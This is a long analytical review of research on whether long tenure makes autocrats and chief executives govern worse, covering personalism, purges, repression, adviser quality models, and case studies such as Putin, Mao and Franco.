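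Dictators who took at least two separate steps to control the security forces generally lasted much longer than those who stopped after one. This doesn't show that such power grabs prolong a dictator's rule. Some of the gap would exist even if the steps had no effect, because dictators who fall early have less time to take a second one.

Personalist regimes have also become more common, rising from 23 per cent of autocracies in 1988 to 40 per cent by 2010, according to CNAS (2021), an American think tank.

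### Growth under personal and constrained rulers

If personalism makes long rule harmful, countries should do worse when power becomes more personal, and tenure should matter much less after controlling for personalism. Blattman and colleagues provide some evidence on both points. They compared income per person before and after changes of regime, using country and year fixed effects. They also controlled for income in the four previous years, because slumps often precede such changes. Using an index of how far a ruler has consolidated power, they found that income after the first year was about 1 per cent lower in a personalist autocracy than in an autocracy with working institutions. They found no detectable difference between autocracies with working institutions and democracies.

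The estimated penalty depends heavily on how personalism is measured. Blattman and colleagues found a statistically significant penalty with only two of the six measures they tried, the index of consolidated power and a count of the political bodies able to block a decision. They found none with the score built from the eight questions. Most of the correlations between the six measures are only about 0.2, so researchers who use different measures often classify different countries as personalist. Mao's China, for example, counts as personal rule on only some of them.

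Blattman and colleagues also added the leader's tenure to their regressions, partly because of the argument that leaders change policy as they learn whom they like. The personalist penalty barely changed. Tenure itself had a tiny positive coefficient, about 0.02 percentage points of growth per year in office, which was usually indistinguishable from zero. Papaioannou and van Zanden, by contrast, found a loss of growth in Africa and the Near East. The samples differ a lot, since Blattman and colleagues cover most of the world and include democracies, but the Blattman result makes it hard to argue that long tenure slows growth everywhere.

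Nyrup (2020), in *The Myth of the Benevolent Autocrat?*, went further by comparing each autocrat with himself over time. One measure was how experienced ministers were relative to the ruler. An autocrat who keeps replacing his old colleagues removes people who could organise against him and ends up among newcomers who depend on him. The other measure was the strength of civil society, meaning independent organisations outside the state.

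Outside oil-rich states, growth was faster under the same autocrat when he was more constrained. Where civil society was of average strength, halving the ministers' relative experience was associated with growth 0.8 percentage points lower the next year. A change in the strength of civil society about as large as that between Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and the start of Hun Sen's rule was associated with a difference in growth of roughly 3 points. Each constraint mattered less where the other was strong. Neither had a detectable effect in democracies, where voters can remove a bad leader.

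Nyrup excluded countries that get more than a fifth of their income from natural resources, because oil money can pay for repression. But when he included all autocrats, neither constraint had a detectable effect, so the finding depends on whether that exclusion is justified.

His evidence on recessions makes the result more believable. Constrained autocrats were more likely to lose power after income fell by more than 6 per cent than similar autocrats who had avoided such a fall, while unconstrained autocrats were no more likely to lose power after one. A ruler who can lose his job over a slump has a reason to prevent one, and that reason weakens if he gets rid of the people who could remove him.

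Nyrup also found that growth declined with tenure, by about 0.1 points a year, but that the decline disappeared once he controlled for the two constraints. He concluded that growth falls under long-serving autocrats mainly because they become less constrained. However, he included tenure as a linear term in regressions with both leader and year effects, so the tenure estimates probably depend on interrupted careers or irregularities in how the data count years. The results on constraints don't have this problem, but causation could still run partly in the other direction, because an autocrat who sees trouble coming may sack his ministers before the economy turns down.

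### Purges and reshuffles

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda found that military purges became more common as dictators' tenure increased. Only 7 dictators began their takeover of the security forces with a purge alone, and they lasted less than four years on average. This evidence favors the familiar picture of a dictator who trusts fewer people and purges more of them every year over the model of Melnick and colleagues. Their model predicts fewer purges over time, since a leader who has already got rid of the people he dislikes has fewer left to remove.

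Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, studied cabinets under 402 autocrats in 109 countries between 1967 and 2020. In a typical year, an autocrat dismissed about one in seven of his top officials and moved about one in seven to another post. Autocrats who dismissed more officials were more likely to lose power, and those who reshuffled more were less likely to.

Their explanation is that each dismissal shows the remaining officials what may happen to them. The dismissed man may also be angry and have powerful friends. In 1976 Angola's president dismissed his interior minister, Nito Alves, who stayed on in the ruling party's top ranks for months and then launched a coup. The coup failed only because Cuban troops intervened. In Niger in 2023, the president decided to dismiss the head of his guard, who overthrew him two days later.

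A reshuffle moves an official before he can build a following but lets him keep his income and rank. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus has reshuffled his officials for decades. Of the eight men who headed his security police between 1994 and 2020, seven went on to other posts, including defence minister, ambassador and head of a state company. After the mass protests of 2020, he moved the officials who had failed to prevent them to other posts in the state administration.

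Melnick and colleagues similarly argue that supporters are loyal when they expect to keep their places. But an autocrat who suspects a plot will dismiss more people and is also more likely to fall, whether or not the dismissals did him any harm. Baturo and Olar controlled for failed coups and other signs of danger, but they accept that their data can't prove cause and effect. They also had to treat nearly everyone who disappeared from a cabinet as dismissed, including some who had retired or died.

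If they are right, dictators who keep dismissing people tend not to last, and those still in power after twenty years will mostly be the ones who learned to move people between posts. Mobutu carried out bloody purges in his first couple of years and then rotated his officials, reshuffling his cabinet some 60 times during his rule. His ministers knew they could come back however corrupt or inefficient they had been. Mugabe, by contrast, replaced much of his cabinet after about twenty years in power, according to Nyrup's data.

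So there is no general rule that purges grow with time. The rise in military purges may still be real, because the index counts officers whom the dictator imprisoned or killed, while Baturo and Olar counted ministers who left for almost any reason. A dictator could become harsher with his army even as he treats his cabinet more gently.

Reshuffles are also a problem for Nyrup's measure of constraints. Lukashenko's officials have a lot of experience, which would count as a check on him under that measure, but he moves them between posts to keep them from becoming one.

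### Repression early and late in a tenure

Long rule may lead to repression through personalism. *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) used graded measures of personalism and found that repression rises as a dictator concentrates power. Because tenure gives him time to do this, one would expect many long-serving dictators to become more repressive. But measures of personalism and repression can overlap. For example, imprisoning officers without a fair trial counts towards the eight-question personalism score, and most people would also call it repression.

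Personal control of the security forces can also make repression harder to see. Chin, Song and Wright (2023), in *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships*, argue that dictators use personally controlled forces both to crush peaceful uprisings and to deter them. People who expect the police to shoot may stay at home, so the police don't have to shoot. The model of Melnick and colleagues also predicts fewer revolts as a leader becomes established. This could explain why freedom of assembly shrinks with tenure while the Political Terror Scale stays flat, although the result for torture is harder to explain this way.

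*Repressing for reputation* (Licht and Allen, 2018) provides the main evidence against a steady rise in repression. Licht and Allen argue that a new leader has the most to gain from repression, because nobody yet knows how he will respond to dissent and his opponents are tempted to test him. Repressing hard at the start gives him a reputation for toughness, so he has less need to increase repression later. This applies only to leaders who break with the previous regime, because a successor from inside it can rely on its existing reputation.

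Licht and Allen studied changes in the intensity of repression between 1990 and 2005. Leaders who broke with the old regime increased repression in the short term, then became less likely to change its level the longer they stayed in power. Leaders tied to the previous administration showed neither pattern.

A leader who rarely changes the level of repression may be keeping it high. A dictator who filled the prisons in his first year and kept them full for the next twenty would fit Licht and Allen's result. Their result contradicts the idea that repression keeps increasing the longer a ruler stays in power.

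The two studies' findings are more similar than they appear for leaders who broke with the old regime, since both show most of the change in the early years. In Melnick and colleagues' study, this is partly because they chose a logarithmic curve. The findings differ mainly on leaders who inherit a working regime. Licht and Allen found no link between tenure and repression among these leaders, while Melnick and colleagues estimated one average effect for all leaders. That average could come mainly from leaders who took over from outside and spent their first years suppressing opposition.

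The best-supported claim is therefore fairly narrow. Under the same leader, freedom of assembly tends to shrink and torture tends to become somewhat more common over the years, and most of the change probably comes early. This finding rests on expert ratings, but it doesn't depend on which leaders stay in power. There is little support for the stronger claim that rulers in general grow steadily more violent the longer they rule.

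Even the narrower claim describes a small effect. Melnick and colleagues estimate that torture rises between a leader's first year and his tenth by about as much as it would if his winning coalition shrank by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ruler who uses his time in office to free himself from his party and generals could shrink the coalition by much more than that, though Brezhnev stayed in power for a long time without freeing himself from either.

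## Why long-serving rulers get worse advice

A ruler who replaces independent colleagues with people who depend on him also changes what he hears, so his decisions could get worse even if his aims and judgement stay the same. His advisers may know about a problem and hide it from him, or he may have chosen advisers who don't notice it. The remedies differ, because frightened experts might speak up if he stopped punishing people for bringing bad news, while loyal but less capable advisers might still have nothing useful to say.

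### Fear, loyalty and ability

The economist Ronald Wintrobe used the term "dictator's dilemma" for the problem that the more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about what they think and know. In an example from Papaioannou and van Zanden, an economics minister makes bad figures look better because they may suggest that he is doing his job badly or, worse, that the ruler's own policy has failed. The ruler knows that ministers do this, so he stops trusting even their accurate reports. He has the same trouble judging loyalty, since nobody who dislikes him will say so.

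Papaioannou and van Zanden expect dictators to get worse advice the longer they rule. Many dictators start out leading a team that staged a coup or won a disputed election, and its members can still argue with them. Over the years the dictator removes the more independent members and relies on relatives and others who seem safe. He ends up in a "disinformation trap", where he trusts nobody and has no sound basis for decisions. The trap is hard to escape, because a minister who reports this year's harvest honestly may have to explain why the figure reported last year was so much higher. This is plausible, but they didn't measure what people told dictators.

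Rulers face a loyalty–competence trade-off when choosing advisers, because able advisers may betray them and loyal ones have worse judgment. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this trade-off in a 2011 paper, *Dictators and Their Viziers*, which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first model of the problem. In a 2013 Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the two described it as a "toy model", good for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts.

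In the model in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016), subordinates choose how loyal to be, and their choice depends on their other options. An able official can hope that the next ruler will want him too, so he has less reason to work at keeping the present one in power than an incompetent official, who may never find another employer.

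Punishment has opposite effects in the two theories. A minister who expects to suffer for bad news will hide it, so a harsher ruler learns less. But an adviser tempted to mislead the ruler on behalf of the ruler's enemies has more to fear from a harsh ruler, so he is more likely to tell the truth. A ruler can have both problems at once, and then it isn't obvious whether he would learn more by being kinder or crueller.

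### A model of declining advice

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) extends the trade-off into a theory of "degenerate autocracy", in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other.

In the model, a ruler is vulnerable in some periods and safe in others, and can't tell which. He can take a precaution that keeps him in office either way but reduces his payoff, or he can go without it. He loses office only if he is vulnerable and takes no precaution. To learn whether he is vulnerable, he appoints an adviser and chooses how accurate the adviser is, from no better than a coin toss to always right.

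Suppose the ruler is vulnerable in 20 per cent of periods, missing the danger is fatal, and advisers are always honest. An adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time misses the danger in 1 per cent of all periods (5 per cent of 20 per cent), so the chance of at least one fatal mistake over twenty periods is about 18 per cent. An adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time misses it in 6 per cent of periods, which raises the chance over twenty periods to about 71 per cent. Rulers would therefore always choose the more accurate adviser if advisers were honest.

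But the adviser may lie. He gains nothing from a false alarm, but if he sees danger, he can tell the ruler that all is well and hope that the opponent takes over and rewards him. His signal may be wrong, however, and if the ruler was actually safe, the ruler stays in power, discovers the lie and punishes him.

The more accurate adviser can be more confident that the lie will work. In 100 periods, the ruler is vulnerable in 20, and an adviser with 95 per cent accuracy sees the danger in 19 of them. He also sees danger by mistake in 4 of the 80 safe periods, so when he sees danger, he is right 19 times out of 23, or 83 per cent. An adviser with 70 per cent accuracy is right only 14 times out of 38, or 37 per cent, so betraying the ruler would not be worth the risk for him unless the reward was huge.

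Let *q* be the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, *θ* the adviser's accuracy, *w* his pay for loyalty and *π* his punishment for lying. Then:

smallest reward that tempts him = *w* + (*w* + *π*) × (1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*) ÷ *qθ*

If the less accurate adviser never lies, the more accurate one becomes the more dangerous choice once he lies in more than about 26 per cent of the cases where he sees danger. The table shows how this could happen, with pay set at 1 and punishment at 5. The opponent's rewards average 2 and follow an exponential distribution, so small rewards are much more common than large ones. The ruler doesn't know how large a reward his adviser can expect.

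| Adviser's accuracy | Smallest tempting reward | Chance he lies when he sees danger | Share of periods in which the ruler takes precautions | Chance the ruler falls within twenty periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.3 | 32% | 16% | 77% |
| 85% | 5.2 | 7% | 27% | 58% |
| 70% | 11.3 | 0.4% | 38% | 71% |

A ruler would be safest with the middle one of these advisers, less safe with the worst, and least safe with the best. The argument therefore implies that dictators pass over the best advisers, but not that they look for fools.

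The more a ruler stands to lose, the less accurate his best choice of adviser will be. A more accurate adviser raises fewer false alarms, so the ruler takes fewer unnecessary precautions. A ruler who could lose office and live comfortably will give that benefit a lot of weight, while one who expects execution will care more about betrayal. With the numbers above, if losing office is six times as bad for the ruler as taking a precaution, he does best with an adviser who is right about 89 per cent of the time. If it is fifteen times as bad, he does best with one who is right about 86 per cent of the time.

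Repression makes losing power more dangerous for a ruler. After each struggle for power, the winner decides whether to execute the loser. An execution removes a rival and makes a challenge in the next period less likely. But it also gives the ruler a reputation for killing rivals, so whoever overthrows him will be afraid to let him live in case he returns to power and does it again. He can't undo this reputation, and further executions don't add to the danger, so he continues them. He also appoints less able advisers than before, because losing power would now put his life at greater risk.

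When rulers spare each other, losing office is less dangerous and need not end their careers. Egorov and Sonin point out that 17 of the 54 leaders of nineteenth-century Mexico held the office more than once. But this peaceful arrangement lasts only under some conditions. A violent one is always possible, because a ruler who expects his successor to kill him whatever he does has no reason to spare his own rivals.

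### What the model leaves out

In this model, a ruler's advisers get worse when he first executes a rival, and their quality stays the same after that. Years in office have no separate effect. If everyone expects executions from the start, the advisers are poor from the first day. Their quality therefore declines under a single ruler only if he spares his rivals at first and later begins executing them. A long tenure gives him more opportunities to begin, but the evidence that repression grows with tenure is weak for rulers in general.

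Egorov and Sonin also write that a frightened ruler's choice of advisers makes a fatal mistake more likely. If "fatal" means that he loses office, their equations imply the opposite, because he picks a weaker adviser to make his fall less likely. In the example, raising the stakes from six to fifteen cuts his chance of falling within twenty periods from about 61 per cent to 58. He makes more wrong decisions (in 14.4 per cent of periods, up from 12.5), but the extra mistakes are needless precautions.

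Egorov and Sonin also address a different kind of error, an invasion that ruins the regime. They add that advisers the ruler chose because they were easy to trust will also misjudge questions where betrayal isn't an option, such as how a neighbour's army will fight. This is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from their model, which they say is not a theory of war.

Another assumption is that each adviser serves for one period only. Real rulers keep some advisers for decades and learn a good deal about them. Melnick and colleagues built their theory on this learning, which could improve advice over time, since a ruler who has had twenty years to find out whom he can trust may have found people who are both loyal and able. Whether advice gets worse with tenure then depends on whether his fear grows faster than his knowledge of the people around him.

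A ruler can also appoint a council. Treason is then riskier for any one member, because another may report the danger honestly. Egorov and Sonin show that a ruler with two advisers can risk appointing more competent ones than a ruler with a single adviser, but they find that he still chooses less competent advisers when he has more to lose.

### Whom rulers appoint

The most detailed evidence comes from China's army. In *How the Party Commands the Gun* (2022; journal version 2024), Mattingly studied the careers of 674 senior officers between 1978 and 2019. He counted an officer as tied to a leader if the two had worked in the same military region while the leader held a party post that dealt with the army. For instance, Xi Jinping sat on defence committees with regional commanders when he governed Fujian province, and later promoted some of them.

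A tie to one of the top leaders raised an officer's chance of reaching the party's Central Committee from about 21 to 41 per cent. Combat experience raised it more, by about 31 points, and a college or military academy education raised it by 13. When Mattingly analysed all three together with age, background and other traits, the figures fell to 15 points for ties, 24 for combat experience and 9 for education. So Chinese leaders preferred officers they knew, but also officers with signs of ability. These results don't show that the officers with ties were worse at their jobs, since a leader may promote someone he has worked with because he has seen that person do good work.

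Mattingly argued that the balance between loyalty and competence in choosing Chinese generals depends on the kind of threat a leader faces. Around the party congresses of 1987 and 2012, when the leadership was split, 39 per cent of the generals on the Central Committee had ties to a top leader, compared with 21 per cent at other times. Around the 1997 congress, when a war with the United States over Taiwan seemed possible, 23 per cent had combat experience, compared with 6 per cent at other times.

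One of these comparisons rests on two congresses and the other on only one. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced Mattingly's results from his own data, but when they measured domestic threats in other ways, the result for loyalty changed in size and even in direction. The result for foreign threats held up better. Mattingly (2024), in *Response to Jetter and Swasito (2024)*, questioned the quality of their alternative data and argued that deciding what counts as a threat takes knowledge of the country. He is probably right about that, but the finding then depends on one scholar's reading of a few events.

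Even if the finding holds, it has little to do with tenure. Xi was only just taking over at the 2012 congress, so its emphasis on loyalty came at the start of his rule. *The Decline of Factions in the PLA*, a later analysis by Mattingly, found that promotion networks mattered much less under Xi than under his predecessor, Hu Jintao, who served for about ten years. This counts against the idea that rulers rely more on personal ties the longer they serve, though a ruler with a firm grip on the whole army may have less need of a faction within it.

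Rulers may also be wary of people who could replace them, including good advisers. Jost and Mattingly (2025), in *Networks of coercion*, mapped ties between China's civilian leaders and 34,140 officers from 1927 to 2014. Civilians with strong military ties were more likely to reach the Central Committee but less likely to reach the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top. This disadvantage was largest for civilians outside the leader's own circle.

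*Mao's last revolution* (Bai and Zhou, 2019) is the closest study of how the quality of advisers changes over time under a single ruler. Bai and Zhou used biographies of Central Committee members from 1945 to 1982 and found that during the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, Mao purged competent members and replaced them with mediocre ones. He was more likely to purge able members if they were also young. Bai and Zhou suggest that young, able officials could expect to work for his successor and so put less effort into loyalty, much as in Zakharov's theory.

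Mao had ruled China for about 17 years when this began, which fits the idea that advice gets worse late in a long tenure. In Bai and Zhou's account, Mao needed able people to win power and set up the new state, but could do without them once it was secure. Egorov and Sonin's ruler, by contrast, drops able advisers because he is in danger. Both explanations could be true of different rulers, or of Mao in different years, but one man's purges are not enough evidence to tell which is more common.

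Research on Argentina under military rule gives some support to the idea that poor prospects make people loyal. Mattingly cites a 2020 study by Scharpf and Gläßel, which found that the least capable officers tended to join the secret police. These officers had little chance of a good career elsewhere, which tied them to the regime.

Evidence from Kenya suggests that autocrats do not simply surround themselves with loyalists. Hassan (2017), in *The Strategic Shuffle*, studied 8,000 local security appointments from the 1990s and argued that the president posted officers based on their likely loyalty and each area's importance to the next election. Officers from his own ethnic group were presumably more loyal, and he could send them where he planned to use force against opponents. Hassan later extended the data to about 20,000 posts between 1963 and 2012. The largest rival group still made up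 ten per cent of the security forces, according to the Naval Postgraduate School, an American military university.

So Kenya's presidents could put loyalists where loyalty mattered and use a wider range of people elsewhere, which eases the trade-off considerably. But Hassan's data concern policemen and local officials. A president has only a few close advisers, and he can't move the disloyal ones to a quiet district and still benefit from their advice.

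None of these studies measures, for a large number of rulers, how good each ruler's advisers were in his fifth year and in his twentieth. Nyrup's figures on ministers' experience relative to the ruler come fairly close, but an experienced minister can still be a poor adviser. The claim that advice gets worse with tenure therefore depends heavily on theory and individual cases.

### The invasion of Ukraine

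Vladimir Putin had led Russia for about 22 years when he ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Egorov and Sonin think he had come to rely on old personal connections instead of professional officials. He gave senior government jobs to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. This fits the trade-off between loyalty and competence, since a bodyguard owes his career to the ruler and probably can't judge the state of the Ukrainian army.

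Another possible explanation for the same decision is the dictator's dilemma. Officials in the army and intelligence services may have known that the plan was bad and kept quiet. It is hard to tell these explanations apart because very little is public about what the officials believed or what they wrote in their reports.

Egorov and Sonin also cite an account that fits neither explanation, in which Putin ignored the advice of military and foreign affairs experts, in public and in private, unless it fully supported going to war. If so, good advice existed and some of it reached him. Most foreign analysts who considered the costs had concluded that he was bluffing, because a war would be so expensive for both sides. Anyone in Moscow could have read that argument in a newspaper. The problem may then have been less what his advisers knew or said than how he responded to disagreement.

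He may also have understood the risks better than this suggests and wanted Ukraine badly enough to accept them. Better advisers wouldn't have changed his aims. Leaders with free newspapers and expert staffs also misjudge wars. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that the United States drastically underestimated the cost of what followed its 2003 invasion of Iraq, though they note that the invasion itself went to plan and did not threaten stability at home.

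Their other examples of disastrous decisions make a poor case for an effect of tenure:

- Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands less than four months after becoming president.
- Pol Pot's collectivisation of Cambodia began in his first year.
- Hitler attacked the Soviet Union after eight years in power.
- Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait after eleven years as president.
- Nicholas II had ruled Russia for twenty years when he entered the First World War.

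Egorov and Sonin chose these cases because they ended badly, and left out dictators who had equally weak advisers but avoided disaster. The list suggests that unchecked rulers can make terrible decisions, but not that they need decades in office to do so.

### The Great Leap Forward

Mao's attempt to industrialise China at great speed between 1958 and 1962 caused mass famine. The dictator's dilemma seems to fit this case best. Local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain based on those reports. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign at a party meeting in Lushan. Mao had the party denounce him, and other officials could see what would happen to them if they criticised it too.

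The officials may have acted more from ambition than from fear of Mao. Farley (2011), in *Displays of Loyalty*, summarises a study by Kung and Chen that points to this explanation. The top of the party had three levels: about twenty Politburo members, then the full members of the Central Committee, then its alternate members. The Politburo was nearly closed to anyone who hadn't fought alongside Mao before 1949. Promotion was still possible at the levels below it, which gave officials there a reason to outdo each other in zeal for the campaign.

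An official who exaggerates the harvest to win promotion does as much damage as one who does it out of fear. But ambition of this kind has no obvious connection with how long the ruler has been in power. A new leader who rewarded the same kind of zeal would get much the same reports.

The loyalty–competence trade-off explains less about the Great Leap, because the purge of able officials that Bai and Zhou found began in 1966, several years after the famine. If Mao's advisers were at their best before the purge, he launched the campaign with a fairly capable group around him. Bad news also reached him at least once, through Peng, but Mao punished Peng and continued the campaign.

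### Franco's reforms

Francisco Franco did the opposite of what these theories predict. Between 1957 and 1959, after about twenty years in power, he brought competent technocrats into Spain's government, and their reforms laid the foundation for the country's "economic miracle". Egorov and Sonin mention this case but argue that the reforms followed a drastic fall in repression, so low repression and good advisers still went together.

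That reply supports the general idea better than it supports the model. In the model, a ruler who has executed his opponents keeps his reputation for life, and the danger of losing office stays high however gently he governs afterwards. Franco had executed opponents on a huge scale during and after the civil war, so the model implies that he should have gone on preferring weak advisers until he died. To explain why he didn't, the model would have to assume that reputations fade. A long tenure could then improve a ruler's advice by giving him time to become less afraid.

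Spain was also running out of foreign currency in the late 1950s, and Franco may have turned to economists simply because he needed them. Mattingly similarly found that Chinese leaders promoted experienced officers when war seemed possible. In both cases, rulers turned to able people when they faced a problem that loyal ones couldn't solve.

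## Fixed policies and overconfidence in long-serving leaders

Franco changed course after twenty years, whereas most people expect a long-serving dictator to keep doing what he did in his first years and to grow more certain that he is right. That expectation combines three claims: a leader's policies change less the longer he stays, his beliefs become fixed so that he stops learning from events, and holding power makes him overconfident, meaning that he overrates his judgement or his chances of success.

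Fixed policies, a closed mind and overconfidence can each occur without the others. A president with an open mind may have fixed policies because parliament blocks his bills. Mao was confident in both 1958 and 1966, yet both times he overturned his country's policies, nine and seventeen years after taking power. Evidence that old leaders stick to old policies therefore doesn't show that they are overconfident.

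### Policy after a change of leader

Most research on the first claim looks at what happens when a new leader takes over. In her 1981 book *Do New Leaders Make a Difference?*, the political scientist Valerie Bunce compared the United States with the Soviet bloc and found that successions led to policy change in both. Rivals for the top job argue over policy, and the winner makes changes during his honeymoon period. In their introduction to *Leadership in a Changing China*, Chen and Zhong (2005) quote her conclusion that the process seemed "very similar, East and West".

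Her earlier article, *The Succession Connection* (Bunce 1980), described a cycle in the Soviet bloc. Governments did more for ordinary people during and just after a struggle for the leadership, and less once someone had clearly won. She found this pattern in investment, budgets, income and consumption growth, and leaders' promises. She attributed it to a leader's need for different supporters at different stages. In this account, a leader's priorities change during his tenure for much the same reasons as an American politician's, and his state of mind has little to do with it.

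Roeder (1985) retested this cycle on Soviet evidence in *Do New Soviet Leaders Really Make a Difference?* and did not find it. He proposed that a general secretary's ability to innovate depends on how far he has consolidated power. A new one has colleagues who can block him, so his big changes may have to wait. In the retest, Roeder's predictions held up significantly more often than Bunce's. Nikita Khrushchev, for example, was a late innovator who had led the party for nine years when he split it into industrial and agricultural branches in 1962.

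Bunce and Roeder were still arguing about the timing a year later, in *The Effects of Leadership Succession in the Soviet Union* (1986). The Soviet record could hardly settle the question, because only four men led the party between Stalin's early successors and Mikhail Gorbachev, and two of them died within about fifteen months of taking over. If Roeder is right, though, the first claim is wrong for at least part of a tenure, because entrenchment would give a leader more freedom to change policy.

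Research on foreign policy covers many more countries. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015) studied United Nations votes in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*. Leeds and Mattes (2022) added military alliances, economic sanctions and trade in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*. They argue that a new leader who represents different social groups from his predecessor is likely to change foreign policy. Democracies were steadier than non-democracies on alliances, UN votes and sanctions, even when the supporting groups changed. On trade, both were more likely to change course.

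An autocracy may keep the same allies for thirty years because the same generals and businessmen have backed its ruler throughout. Replacing him with a younger man who had the same backers might change very little. However, Dreher and Jensen (2013), in *Country or leader?*, found some evidence of a more general shift under new rulers, whose governments voted with the United States more often on important UN votes between 1985 and 2008.

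Domestic spending seems to respond slowly to a change of leader. *Do Leaders Affect Government Spending Priorities?* (Brender and Drazen, 2009) found that in democracies a change of leader had no significant short-run effect on how governments divided their budgets. Over four years the changes were larger, mainly in developed countries. The best causal evidence comes from close national elections since 1945. When the incumbent narrowly lost, policy changed more afterwards and the country tended to perform better than when the incumbent narrowly won.

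None of this research shows that a leader's policies become more fixed with time. It compares new leaders with long-serving ones, and a new leader could change policy sharply even if his predecessor had been revising it steadily for twenty years. Testing the claim would require comparing how much the same leader changes policy in his third year and in his fifteenth.

Even a clear slowdown in reform would be hard to interpret. Suppose a president takes office wanting ten reforms, and each year passes a third of those still outstanding. He passes about 3.3 in his first year, 0.7 in his fifth and 0.1 in his tenth. Policy has almost stopped changing because he has done most of what he planned, not because he has become more rigid. Elected leaders do tend to reform quickly at the start of a term and then slow down, partly because reforms that take years to show results may lose them the next election.

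### Chief executives who stay too long

The second claim, about fixed beliefs, is easier to study in companies because there are thousands of chief executives, many leave within a decade, and profits and share prices give some measure of how well their decisions turned out.

Donald Hambrick and Gregory Fukutomi set out the best-known theory in a 1991 article, *The Seasons of a CEO's Tenure*. They divided a tenure into five stages:

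- A new chief executive does what the board hired him to do.
- He experiments with other approaches.
- He settles on the theme that he thinks works best.
- He makes smaller changes that fit this theme.
- In the last stage, which they called dysfunction, he has lost interest in the job but has more power than ever.

During these stages, the leader's knowledge of the job grows quickly at first and then levels off. Meanwhile, his interest declines, his power rises, and he hears from fewer and more filtered sources. Performance should therefore improve while he is learning and get worse once there is little left to learn. Roberto (2023), who teaches management, adds that long-serving executives tend to credit themselves with successes that owed much to colleagues, a growing industry or luck. Boards impressed by the early years may also stop checking on them.

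The theory was plausible, but the article did not test it. That same year, *Stale in the Saddle* (Miller, 1991) reported that companies with long-serving chief executives were less likely to have a strategy and structure suited to their markets. This mismatch was associated with worse financial results. The link between long tenure and mismatch was strongest in uncertain markets and in companies with concentrated ownership. If the chief executive is one of the few owners, he is hard to dismiss, which makes these companies more like dictatorships than other businesses are.

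Miller and Shamsie (2001), in *Learning across the life cycle*, studied the heads of all the major Hollywood studios from 1936 to 1965. As their tenures went on, these men experimented less with the kinds of film they made, and their studios' financial performance rose and then fell. Experiments were more likely to pay off late in a tenure, when the studio heads tried fewer of them. They seem to have stopped learning. But television was well established by 1965, and a studio head who had served for twenty years by then had lost much of his audience for reasons unrelated to him.

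Long tenure seems to harm performance sooner where conditions change quickly. Henderson, Miller and Hambrick (2006), in *How quickly do CEOs become obsolete?*, followed 98 chief executives of food companies and 228 of computer companies. In the stable food industry, performance improved steadily with tenure and fell only among the few who stayed beyond ten to fifteen years. In the faster-changing computer industry, performance was highest when chief executives started and declined from there.

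Their explanation differs from the five stages. They argued that a chief executive arrives with fairly fixed ideas about how his business works and never changes them much. These ideas become outdated over a long tenure because the world changes, not because long service closes his mind, and how long this takes depends on the industry. By the same reasoning, a ruler who formed his view of foreign powers at 30 could already be out of date when he took office at 60.

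### When performance turns down

Estimates of when chief executives' performance peaks and declines vary far more than is often suggested. A common claim, which FFI, a family-business organisation, describes as well established, is that performance peaks between years four and seven and declines after a decade or more.

Chikunda, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Long-tenured CEOs and firm performance*, provide enough detail to see why. They studied 109 listed companies in New Zealand from 2000 to 2020, with 1,522 yearly observations. Their main measure was Tobin's Q, which divides a company's market value plus its debt by its total assets, so a high figure means that investors value the company at much more than what it owns. After allowing for the company's size, debts and industry and for the chief executive's age, among other things, they estimated:

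change in Tobin's Q = 0.0411 × years in office − 0.0028 × years in office²

Tobin's Q peaks about 7.3 years into a chief executive's tenure, when it is 0.15 higher than under a new chief executive. That gain is small, since Tobin's Q averages 1.84 with a standard deviation of 2.1, and it is gone by year fifteen.

Replacing Tobin's Q with return on assets (profit as a share of what the company owns) moves the peak to 1.4 years of tenure. If the measure is a simple ratio, the estimates then imply that a company's annual return on assets is about 27 percentage points lower under a chief executive in his tenth year than under a new one, which is not believable. Among companies in highly competitive markets, Tobin's Q peaks at 13.5 years, and in less competitive markets there is no detectable pattern.

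A 2019 Harvard Business Review analysis of 747 chief executives of large American companies found that their companies' results often slumped in the second year of tenure, were mediocre from the sixth to the tenth, and then improved.

| Study | Group | When performance was best |
|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | Computer companies | At the start |
| Chikunda and colleagues | New Zealand companies, return on assets | Between years 1 and 2 |
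| Chikunda and colleagues | New Zealand companies, Tobin's Q | Around year 7 |
| Henderson and colleagues | Food companies | Around years 10 to 15 |
| Harvard Business Review | Large American companies | Years 11 to 15 among the best |

There is probably no single turning point. The late recovery among American companies may also be a selection effect. Boards dismiss many poorly performing chief executives within ten years, so those who reach year eleven were mostly better from the start.

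The largest body of evidence favours long tenure. A meta-analysis in the journal *Group & Organization Management* combined 385 studies with about a million observations and found that companies did better under longer-serving chief executives. Experience may explain this, but the same pattern could appear because boards keep good executives and dismiss the rest. The link was weaker in companies with more independent directors. This counts against the view that long-serving leaders do harm because nobody checks them, since closer checking should then have made long tenure look better. The overall result doesn't rule out a decline after many years, because a straight line fitted to mostly short tenures can slope upwards even if performance falls during the longest ones.

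All these studies infer fixed beliefs from poor results. Two others looked more directly at how chief executives think. *Effects of an advancing tenure on CEO cognitive complexity* (Graf-Vlachy, Bundy and Hambrick, 2020) analysed how 684 chief executives answered questions on conference calls with investors. It measured cognitive complexity, roughly how far a person distinguishes between several sides of an issue and connects them. Complexity rose substantially with tenure, and the researchers found no point at which it levelled off or fell. Hambrick had himself proposed the five stages nearly thirty years earlier.

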